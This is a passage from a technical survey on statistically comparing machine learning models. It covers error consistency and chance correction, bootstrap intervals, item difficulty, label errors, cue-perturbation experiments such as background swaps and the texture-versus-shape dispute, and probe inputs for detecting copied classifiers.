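For our pair, 0.31 corresponds to model 2 copying 44% of its results from model 1, or to model 1 copying 25% from model 2. The factor is 1 if the copied model is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues, who are mainly interested in comparing networks with people, therefore recommend choosing items that people get right half the time. Elsewhere they suggest an accuracy of around 75%, which experimenters also like because it keeps people motivated. Motivation isn't a concern with language models, so 50% seems the better target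 when comparing one model with another.

### Luck

In two of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, each observer classified 160 pictures. On a test of that length, two unrelated models of equal accuracy will score anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of cases. A reported score needs an interval around it, and Klein and colleagues obtain one by bootstrapping, which means treating the test items as a stand-in for all the items one might have used:

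1. Write down the two models' results side by side, one row per item.
2. Draw $N$ rows at random with replacement, where $N$ is the number of items. Some rows will appear several times and others not at all. The two results in a row must stay together, since the pairing is what the score measures.
3. Recompute both accuracies, the chance agreement and the error consistency from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
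5. Sort the scores and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

For our pair, the interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.38. With 400 questions in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.19 to 0.42. Klein and colleagues found similar widths in simulations. When the true score was 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and wider if the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. For such models, bootstrap estimates are also too low on short tests, because some resamples contain no errors by one of the models and so score 0.

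They also offer a significance test that simulates pairs of unrelated models. Each round draws a plausible accuracy for each model, given how many items it got right and wrong, and then generates $N$ independent results for each model. The p-value is the share of rounds whose score is at least as far from 0 as the observed score.

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to Model-vs-Human, a benchmark from 2021 in which 52 networks and small groups of people (usually four to six) classified distorted pictures. The benchmark's main conclusion survived: people are more consistent with one another than any network is with people. The fine ranking of networks did not, as every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The broad order was fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 between the published ranking and the resampled ones. Tau is the share of pairs that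 keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept theirs. (Klein and colleagues put this at 88%, which seems to be a slip.)

Differences in accuracy may also explain some of the gap between people and networks, and confidence intervals do not correct for this. People's accuracies are closer to each other's than to the networks', so the maximum possible agreement is higher for two people than for a person and a network. Klein and colleagues point this out but do not estimate how much of the gap it explains.

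Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human data for part of its ranking. It doesn't store the networks' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copying model, assuming each network's accuracy was in the middle of the possible range. A vision transformer trained with CLIP (a method that learns from pictures and their captions) came first, as it had in Model-vs-Human, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier and accuracies no higher than 90%. Most language-model benchmarks easily provide enough trials, but the accuracy limit is getting harder to meet as models improve.

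### Hard items

A long test removes the effect of luck but not the effect of difficulty. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. Two models each answer 95% of the easy items and 35% of the hard ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each half.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.905 |
| Hard half | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.545 |
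| Whole test | 0.5125 | 0.2125 | 0.725 |
| Expected by chance at 65% accuracy | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.545 |

Each model is 65% accurate overall, so the usual formula gives 0.18/0.455, or 0.40. On a test of 1,000 items, the significance test would decisively reject chance. The models agree this much because both do badly on the hard half. There was no copying, and knowing which easy items one model missed would not help you predict which easy items the other missed.

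Engineers met this problem forty years ago. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied safety-critical systems in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. If an input $x$ defeats a randomly chosen version with probability $\theta(x)$, two versions both fail on it with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over inputs, this exceeds the figure for independent failures by exactly the variance of $\theta$. Versions written in isolation therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. In our example $\theta$ is 0.05 or 0.65, its variance is 0.09, and the models are both wrong on 21.25% of items instead of 12.25%. For two models with the same accuracy $a$ and the same $\theta$, error consistency works out as

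$$\kappa = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{a(1-a)} = \frac{0.09}{0.65\times 0.35} \approx 0.40.$$

The effect can be large even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but because difficulty varies across inputs in this case, it takes seventeen.

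Difficulty is very unevenly spread in image benchmarks. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained variants of one network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet photographs, changing the architecture, optimiser, data order and other settings. Error consistency with the base network was about 0.7 whatever they changed, and a new architecture made no more difference than random variation in the hardware. All 13 variants were right on 48.2% of the test images (the "trivial" ones) and all were wrong on 14.3% (the "impossible" ones). The results were nearly the same for eleven deliberately dissimilar networks. When the researchers removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency dropped sharply, to around zero for many pairs of networks.

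Meding and colleagues conclude that the removed images had hidden real differences between the networks. This is probably right, but the size of the drop in agreement exaggerates those differences. They chose which images to remove by the agreement of the same networks they then compared, so part of the drop was guaranteed. With only two networks, the same procedure would delete every agreement and leave only disagreements. They reply that two networks could still agree on the remaining images, which is true in a group of 13 but doesn't remove the bias. It is safer to judge difficulty by models outside the pair being compared.

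If item difficulty can be measured, one remedy is to group the items by difficulty and calculate chance agreement separately in each group. In the invented example, chance agreement is 0.905 in one half and 0.545 in the other. The average is 0.725, which equals the observed agreement, so the corrected score is 0.

A permutation test also controls for item difficulty, and it gives a p-value. You repeatedly shuffle one model's results within the easy items and within the hard items, recomputing the score each time. Each shuffle keeps the model's accuracy on each half but breaks any item-by-item link with the other model's results. Here the shuffled scores would cluster around 0.40, so the observed 0.40 would be unremarkable. Shuffling across the whole test would give scores around 0 and make the same 0.40 look like strong evidence of a link.

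Difficulty ratings from language models are a poor basis for the strata. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated nearly everything as easy, and one put all 250 items in the two lowest difficulty levels. The ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variation in errors, and under 15% for four of the six models where the comparison was possible.

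### When difficulty is itself the clue

A more common way to estimate difficulty is to count how many other models miss each item, or to fit a statistical model to the same information. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, did the latter with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right as

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i),$$

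where $\theta_j$ is now the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. Whatever correlation remains between two models' errors after this adjustment counts as excess.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed two collections of language-model results, one with 72 models and the other with 451. Under baselines that adjust only for accuracy, including the one used in CAPA, the models appeared very similar. Adjusting for item difficulty as well removed most of this similarity, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

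Jo and colleagues' next experiment suggests that related models can look independent when the baseline is fitted to them alone. When they fitted it only to OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, but the similarity among them reappeared as other companies' models were added. Similarly, 40 random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees) that predicted people's incomes looked independent until the analysis included other kinds of classifier. If every model in the sample fails on the same items for the same reason, the method can only attribute those failures to the items' difficulty.

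Correcting for difficulty can hide the shortcuts that models share. Classifiers A and B from the cows-and-camels example fail on the 50 photographs with swapped backgrounds because both rely on the background. If we estimate difficulty from a dozen other classifiers that also rely on it, those 50 photographs will form the "hard" stratum. A and B get nearly everything wrong in that stratum and nearly everything right in the "easy" one, so hardly any variation remains within either, and the correction removes the effect we wanted to find. The hard half of the invented test could also consist of such photographs, and the table would look the same.

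*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) has a milder form of this problem. It tested whether a language model's reasoning in two languages is more similar when both answers are right than when both are wrong in the same way. The difference in similarity was 0.293, but it fell to 0.073 after matching questions on a count of correct answers. That count included the answers under study, so matching removed part of the effect being measured, and the paper treats 0.073 as a lower bound. A difficulty-corrected agreement score can also be read as a lower bound whenever the difficulty estimates come from similar models.

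No statistical test can determine how much difficulty to allow for. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, because it can give each model its own probability of success on each item. They advise researchers to decide in advance, from theory, what the baseline may explain away, to try several reasonable baselines, and to investigate if the results differ. In the larger collection, for instance, they let ability vary along two dimensions, and the models formed two clusters. The clusters seemed to reflect who had built the models rather than the subject of the questions, which persuaded Jo and colleagues that some of the similarity was real.

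When a shortcut is suspected, difficulty is best measured with a source that doesn't use the cue, such as people. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible for networks, and people picked the easier one 81% of the time. The impossible images more often contained several objects or showed an object in an odd way. People can therefore see much of the difficulty in ImageNet, which is evidence against a quirk that only networks share. It doesn't rule out a shortcut, since an odd presentation may be what makes a shortcut fail.

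### Wrong labels

When the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer an item correctly are both marked wrong, so the item looks hard even if it isn't. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. Suppose that 3.3% of labels are wrong, and that two models make independent errors and never give the wrong label's answer. Their error consistency will be 0.39 if each is truly right on 95% of items, but only 0.06 if each is right on 65%. Label errors therefore distort comparisons between strong models most, because they make up a larger share of those models' recorded errors.

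*BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of how well models understand the running time and memory use of programs, offers the reassurance that all models face the same label errors. A wrong label takes the same point from every model, so the gap between two models' scores is steadier than it would be if each had its own set of bad labels. This reassurance holds for rankings, but shared label errors distort agreement scores, except for the plain disagreement rate, which doesn't use the answer key.

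A question may have a bad label if many models give the same "wrong" answer to it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the results of 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of over 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Someone still has to check such questions by hand, because deleting them all would also remove genuine shared mistakes. Experts did this kind of checking for *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) when language models contradicted a dataset's labels.

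Bad labels are not always the main cause of agreement. Meding and colleagues found that bad labels amplified the split between trivial and impossible images but did not create it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors on individual questions correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%.

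### Pairs that share a model

Agreement scores for pairs of models are not independent, because each model appears in many pairs. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and one unusual model shifts the scores of all 14 pairs it appears in. In Bradley's comparison of 666 pairs, Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct was markedly unlike all the other models, so it alone accounts for 36 of the low scores. Kim and colleagues looked for what makes models agree by running regressions over all pairs from collections of up to 349 models, or 60,726 pairs. Treating so many overlapping pairs as independent would make the results seem far more certain than they are.

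The remedy is to resample models instead of pairs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) does this in two stages for a related problem. It first resamples the 53 "runners" that produced its answers, then the cases within each runner. Resampling can draw the same model twice, so for agreement scores one has to drop the pairs that compare a model with itself, since these always score 1.

Testing whether model A is more like B than like C requires an interval for the difference between the two similarity scores. Repeatedly resampling the test items and computing the difference between the scores on each resample gives that interval. Checking whether the scores' separate intervals overlap is the wrong test, because both scores use A's answers and the same items.

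## Perturbing a suspected cue and comparing the responses

Even if an agreement score holds up after checks for chance, accuracy and difficulty, it may apply only to the items on the test. Ordinary test items come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that worked in training works on them too. In an example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the intended rule is to check whether two points in a network lie on the same ring, exactly halfway round from each other. Simply checking whether the points are connected at all gives the same answer for every training input.

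### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On average, two copies gave different labels on 6.9% of items, about a quarter of the rate expected if models of that accuracy made errors independently.

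McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat simple word-matching rules. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, where guessing would have given 50%. On pairs that began with a passive sentence, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", no copy got more than 4% right. The standard test had revealed neither the wide variation on the first kind of pair nor the shared failure on the second. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 copies, those that did well on the word-overlap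 pairs and those that failed had settled in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. Which model it returns then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic, where $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. In the early stages, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, and the early data determine only this difference, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Suppose one fit gives $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and another gives $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$.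 Both imply growth of 0.2 per day, so they match the early data equally well. But the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second under 5%.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from different random seeds. Across the copies, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Much of that increase comes from the drop in accuracy from 76% to 26%, which leaves more room to disagree. After CAPA's adjustment for accuracy, similarity still falls clearly, from about 0.62 to 0.45, but less sharply than raw agreement does.

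Models can learn a shortcut because the training data rewards it, not only because of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so a model has to use it to get the best possible score on that data, and every well-trained copy should learn to do so. Copies can differ only when several rules score equally well. Two models may therefore share a shortcut simply because both trained on data that rewarded it.

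Later work has looked at how much of the variation between copies is real. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the paper estimates that only 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set, compared with 2.08 of 2.24 points for the larger model. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) found that if underspecification has an effect of about one percentage point, one method's one-point lead over another is very likely to be a false finding, whatever the size of the test set.

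A common remedy is to test on a dataset from another source, but this works unevenly. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) ranked question-answering models by accuracy on outside datasets and by reliance on five known shortcuts, measured by how much accuracy dropped on questions that the shortcut couldn't solve. The ranking by accuracy on TriviaQA was close to the ranking by shortcut reliance (Kendall's tau was 0.81). The ranking by accuracy on Natural Questions barely matched it (0.09), far worse than the ranking by accuracy on ordinary test data (0.70).

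Štefánik and colleagues attribute this partly to shortcuts shared by the datasets. A model trained on TriviaQA relied on the shortcuts almost five times as much as one trained on the original data. But TriviaQA was also the best dataset for exposing them, so shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. Deliberately perturbing a chosen cue is more dependable.

### Ways to break a cue

The most informative design, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation, pairs every altered input with its original. A researcher can then see which answers changed as well as how far the average score fell. The meaning of a changed answer depends on the kind of alteration.

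Removing a cue tests whether a model needs it. One can put each cow on a plain grey background, for example, or convert a colour picture to greyscale. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) found that accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points when objects were placed on black, white and noisy backgrounds. Keeping only the cue tests whether it is enough. When the object was painted out and the gap filled in, six representative models still gave the object's label for 13.3% of pictures on average, even though they had 1,000 labels to choose from.

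*Swapping* a cue replaces it with the same feature from another item, such as the background of a randomly chosen image. This can reveal that a model relies on the cue even though it passes the removal test. For example, an animal classifier might rely on the background whenever there is one and use the animal only when the background is blank. It would do well on grey backgrounds and badly on swapped ones.

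A stronger test makes the cue conflict with the true feature, so that the cue indicates a particular wrong answer, as with a cow on sand or the HANS sentences. If there are several classes, the wrong answers are informative too. A classifier that labels a cow on sand "camel" and a cow in snow "reindeer" is relying on the background, whereas unrelated wrong answers may only mean that the edit disrupted the classification. A classifier with two labels can't show this difference, because only one wrong answer is possible. A conflict shows whether the cue or the true feature has more influence when they disagree, but the weaker one may still matter a great deal in ordinary pictures.

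*Masking* covers, blurs or scrambles one region of the input. It is useful when the suspected cue is in a particular region, such as the corner of an X-ray that shows a hospital's metal token. It can't separate cues in the same region, and the mask's outline can reveal the shape of what it hides.

*General corruption*, such as noise or pixelation across the whole image, targets no particular cue, so it serves as a baseline for interpreting other results. If two models respond as similarly to every other perturbation as they do to a background swap, their similar response to the swap is probably not due to the background.

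Similar edits work on text. D'Amour and colleagues had 100 copies of BERT rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. For each copy, they measured the correlation between the gap in its two ratings for a profession and the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the copies relied on the same stereotype to very different degrees, even though they were about equally accurate on the standard test.

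### Similarity as shared invariance

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, turn the idea of matching responses into a formal definition. They assume that each input comes from a list of independent factors $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_m)$, such as the animal's shape and the background, and that some process turns these factors into a picture. A *unit intervention* $\mathcal{A}_i$ changes factor $i$ and leaves the others alone. A model with parameters $\theta$ is invariant to $\mathcal{A}_i$ if its loss (the training measure of how wrong it is) stays the same on average when the factor takes values from across its range:

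$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{D};\theta)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{D};\mathcal{A}_i^{\alpha});\theta)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, and $\mathcal{E}(\mathcal{D};\mathcal{A}_i^{\alpha})$ is the same data with factor $i$ set to $\alpha$. Let $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ be the set of interventions to which a model is invariant. Two models are *mechanistically similar* when $\mathcal{I}(\theta_1) = \mathcal{I}(\theta_2)$. In idealised form, classifiers A and B are invariant to the animal but not to the background, while C is invariant to the background but not to the animal. A and B are therefore mechanistically similar, and neither is similar to C.

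In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues added a tiny square to small photographs, in a position that revealed the label. They trained one network with the squares and one without. They tested both on photographs with the square, without it, with the square in a random position, and with the square in the correct position on a random photograph. Moving the square to a random position substantially reduced the accuracy of the network trained with squares, but made no difference to the other network.

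Despite the word "mechanistic", this definition covers only how a model's outputs respond to interventions, so two models that it classes as similar may still compute their answers differently. The result also depends on which interventions the researcher includes. The definition is binary, so a model that changes 6% of its answers under an intervention and one that changes 60% may both count as "not invariant". Because it uses average loss, a model could also change many answers and still count as invariant if the improvements balanced the new errors.

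Lubana and colleagues also state that a model that is invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together, so researchers would not need to test combinations. This seems to depend on their assumption that the factors are independent. In real data, cues often occur together. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by a majority vote among grass, fences and cloudy skies, and most photographs of cows have all three. Removing any one cue from such a photograph would not change the classification, but removing two would. When there are several suspected cues, it is safer to test combinations as well.

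### The cows and camels, finished

Response profiles keep the item-by-item detail that the definition discards. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and swaps the backgrounds. A changes its answer on 550 of them, B on 530, and both on 480. (Many answers survive because the animal fills most of the frame, leaving little background to swap.)

| | B changes | B does not change |
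|---|---|---|
| A changes | 480 | 70 |
| A does not change | 50 | 400 |

We can compare the two profiles by applying kappa to the labels "changed" and "unchanged" instead of "right" and "wrong". The observed agreement is 0.88. The chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.53 + 0.45 × 0.47 = 0.503, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.503)/(1 − 0.503), or about 0.76.

C changes its answer on only 40 photographs, and A also changes on 25 of these. The observed agreement between A and C is 0.460 and the chance agreement is 0.454, so kappa is about 0.01. This low score is weak evidence that C works differently, because when one model changes on 55% of items and the other on 4%, kappa can't exceed 0.07, even if A changes on every item where C does. The stronger evidence is that A changes on 550 photographs and C on only 40. Kappa is most useful for models that change about equally often, like A and B, because it then shows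 whether they change on the same items.

The kappa of 0.76 for A and B needs the same check for item difficulty as any agreement score, because some photographs have more background to swap than others. Suppose 600 are wide shots and 400 are close-ups. A changes its response on 500 of the wide shots and 50 of the close-ups, and B on 485 and 45. If we calculate chance agreement within each group, it averages 0.74, and kappa falls to 0.54. A and B still agree more than this division explains, perhaps because some of the new backgrounds are more typical of camel or cow pictures than others.

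Counting changed answers also misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer. A model whose probability for "cow" drops from 99% to 60% has reacted strongly but still answers "cow". If the interface returns probabilities, correlating the two models' probability shifts takes these reactions into account.

### What editing alone does

Pasting a cow onto a beach leaves a visible edge and inconsistent lighting, and either might change a model's answer whether or not the model uses backgrounds. A control edit measures this effect. The researcher cuts and pastes in exactly the same way, but puts each cow on different grass and each camel on different sand. The results might look like this:

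| Answers changed, out of 1,000 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background of the opposite kind | 550 | 530 | 40 |
| Different background of the same kind | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Difference | 520 | 495 | 10 |

Editing alone could explain most of C's 40 changes but only a small part of A's and B's. The control also improves the profiles, because the researcher can exclude items where the control edit also changed an answer.

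Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, included this control in a test with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and fish. One set of images put each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and a second set used backgrounds from random classes. The *background gap* is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Their results for two versions of ResNet-50 show how much the control matters:

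| Accuracy | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original images and the random backgrounds, but the control in the middle row shows that the class of the background accounts for less than a third of the first network's loss and more than two thirds of the second's. Without that control, the two networks would look equally dependent on backgrounds.

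Bersch and colleagues instead handle the problem by comparing edited pictures only with each other. They pasted objects into 1,137 backgrounds, ranging from scenes where a similar object belongs to scenes where nothing like it does. All the pictures were edited this way, so editing alone is unlikely to explain a steady decline from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst-matched. The decline remained after they adjusted for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges.

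### Whether different models share sensitivities

All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested showed this decline, losing between 9 and 19 percentage points from the best-matched backgrounds to the worst. The models included convolutional networks (which build up an image from small local patterns), vision transformers (which relate patches across the whole image) and models trained on both pictures and text. The measure of how well a background matched came from the final layers of ten image classifiers, which could make the result circular, but measures based on separately trained visual features gave the same decline. Measures based on word meanings or a dictionary-like hierarchy did not, so the models share a sensitivity to *visual* mismatch. These declines are averages, so two models could each lose 15 points on largely different pictures.

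In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) looked for shared sensitivities without editing the pictures. They used the internal features of one ResNet-50 to find cues that were not part of the object, such as the water around an otter, and people checked which cues were irrelevant to each class. They then ranked the pictures in each of 357 classes by how strongly these cues appeared, and compared accuracy on the top ten and the bottom ten. All 89 models did worse on the bottom ten, usually by 10 to 30 points. Classes with large gaps for one model also tended to have large gaps for others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

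Natural pictures have no editing artefacts, but pictures with and without a cue can differ in other ways. In 15.7% of the classes, models did *worse* on average when the cue was present. For "car wheel", for example, accuracy was 54 points lower on pictures that prominently showed the rest of the car. Many such pictures contained several objects, but the label named only one. All models are scored against the same ambiguous labels, so these pictures would raise the correlation between models even if the models shared no shortcut.

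Wang and colleagues also ran a masking experiment on a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer. They turned image regions grey, blurred them, or cut them into patches and rotated the patches, then recorded how far each model's accuracy dropped. The two models' drops had a correlation of 0.724. Only 630 of the 5,000 combinations of class and feature involved irrelevant cues, and the rest involved parts of the object itself. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect that both models need to see the object. Masking larger regions probably also causes larger drops in any model.

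Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that a model's biases depend far more on what it trains on than on how it trains. Xiao and colleagues' results fit this conclusion, since two networks with the same design but different training data had background gaps that differed by a factor of more than two. But McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT differed enormously on swapped subjects and objects despite having the same training data. The conclusion probably holds for strong cues that are useful to every good model, but not for behavior that the training data do not determine.

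### The dispute over texture

The longest argument about how to perturb a cue concerns texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues published *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which introduced the cue conflict images, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The paper's measure of *shape bias* is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of pictures for which the answer matches the shape and the texture. People mostly went by shape and convolutional networks mostly by texture, and this became a standard account of how the two differ.

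Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the images don't isolate texture. The transferred surface also carries colour and bits of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons for each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

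Instead of setting cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened them one at a time. They shuffled the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt overall shape, and of a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and used greyscale to remove colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
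|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Vision transformer, trained with CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. They make a good case against a strong texture bias. Shuffling the pieces of an image leaves the texture within them intact, so a network that relied mostly on texture should have performed much better than the basic ResNet-50 did.

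The case that local shape matters most is weaker, because the edits differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Shuffling also adds artificial borders between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that some modern training methods resemble their edits. The modern networks may therefore have learned to tolerate broken-up pictures rather than to rely less on local shape.

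*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes further criticisms of the 2019 images. People who were shown the pictures agreed poorly about the textures, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.29, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. Convolutional networks choosing freely from all their labels named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so they usually named neither. This may partly explain the near-zero error consistency that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found between people and networks on cue conflict images.

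Shape bias is a ratio, so it hides such failures. A model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 0.8, as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore score each cue separately, on cleaner images, by how high the model ranks the correct label among all labels. On their images, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, about even, compared with 0.77 on the 2019 images. The separate scores also showed no increase in the use of either cue by networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs, although such training had seemed to make networks rely more on shape. These results come from 20 categories that people had picked for their distinctive shapes or textures. The argument that the new images are better also relies partly on a weak test, which is whether they give the results that Kim, Lee and colleagues expected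 for each training method.

Comparing two models is easier than deciding whether either one has a texture bias, because both receive the same flawed pictures. The flaws still matter if they affect one model more than the other. In Wang and colleagues' masking experiment, rotating patches often reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy a good deal but the vision transformer's hardly at all. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because transformers are unusually robust to rearranged patches of any kind, though the transformer may instead rely less on shape. An edit that distorts outlines without cutting up the picture would help distinguish these explanations.

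## Generating inputs that tell two models apart

Swapping backgrounds only helps if someone already suspects that the background matters. Otherwise, a procedure can look for inputs that tell the models apart by picking them from existing data, drawing them at random, or building them pixel by pixel. Much of this work comes from security researchers who want to know whether one model is a copy of another. Detecting copies is different from finding out whether two models rely on the same cues, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

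### Items that one model gets wrong

The easiest probe inputs to obtain are items that one of the models already gets wrong. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) used them as a baseline for detecting stolen image classifiers. The owner of a model collects images that it misclassifies, sends them to the suspect model, and treats mistakes that the suspect repeats as a sign of copying. The owner needs the correct answers for these images, but only needs labels from the suspect.

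The two language models with accuracies of 90% and 80% show why this works. They give different answers on 19.5% of all questions, but on 55 of the 100 questions that model 1 gets wrong and 155 of the 200 that model 2 gets wrong. A question from either list is therefore much more likely to separate them than a random one. Godinot and colleagues prove a general lower bound. If the models disagree on a share $\delta$ of inputs, the model whose errors we use has accuracy $\alpha$, and the other has accuracy $\alpha'$, then the share of those errors on which they differ is at least

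$$\frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}.$$

When the first model is right, the two can differ only if the second is wrong, which happens on at most $1-\alpha'$ of all inputs. Any further disagreements must be on inputs the first model gets wrong. For model 2's errors, the lower bound on the share where the models disagree is (0.195 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.475, and the true share is 0.775. For model 1's errors, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

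This baseline did about as well as the best published methods on two collections of stolen and unrelated models, and it did better on one dataset. Most of those methods are far more complex. The measure was how many copies each method caught while wrongly flagging at most 5% of unrelated models. Godinot and colleagues conclude that the field needs harder tests. For models that nobody copied, repeated mistakes may only mean that the items are hard or mislabelled, so the checks for both still apply.

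### Random inputs

Sometimes there are no test items at all, and nobody even knows what a model is for. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023), in *Black Boxes, White Noise*, asked whether random numbers could replace real data. Their best method has four steps:

1. Generate 20,000 inputs of the right shape, with every value drawn at random between −1 and 1. As pictures, these look like static.
2. Record the probability that each model gives to each class on each input.
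3. For each class, calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the two models' probabilities. It is high if the inputs that look most like a "7" to one model also look most like a "7" to the other.
4. Average over the classes. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes count 0.2 or more as similar and 0.1 or less as dissimilar.

The calculation needs only inputs and output probabilities, though the study also used the models' files to check that their inputs and outputs had compatible shapes.

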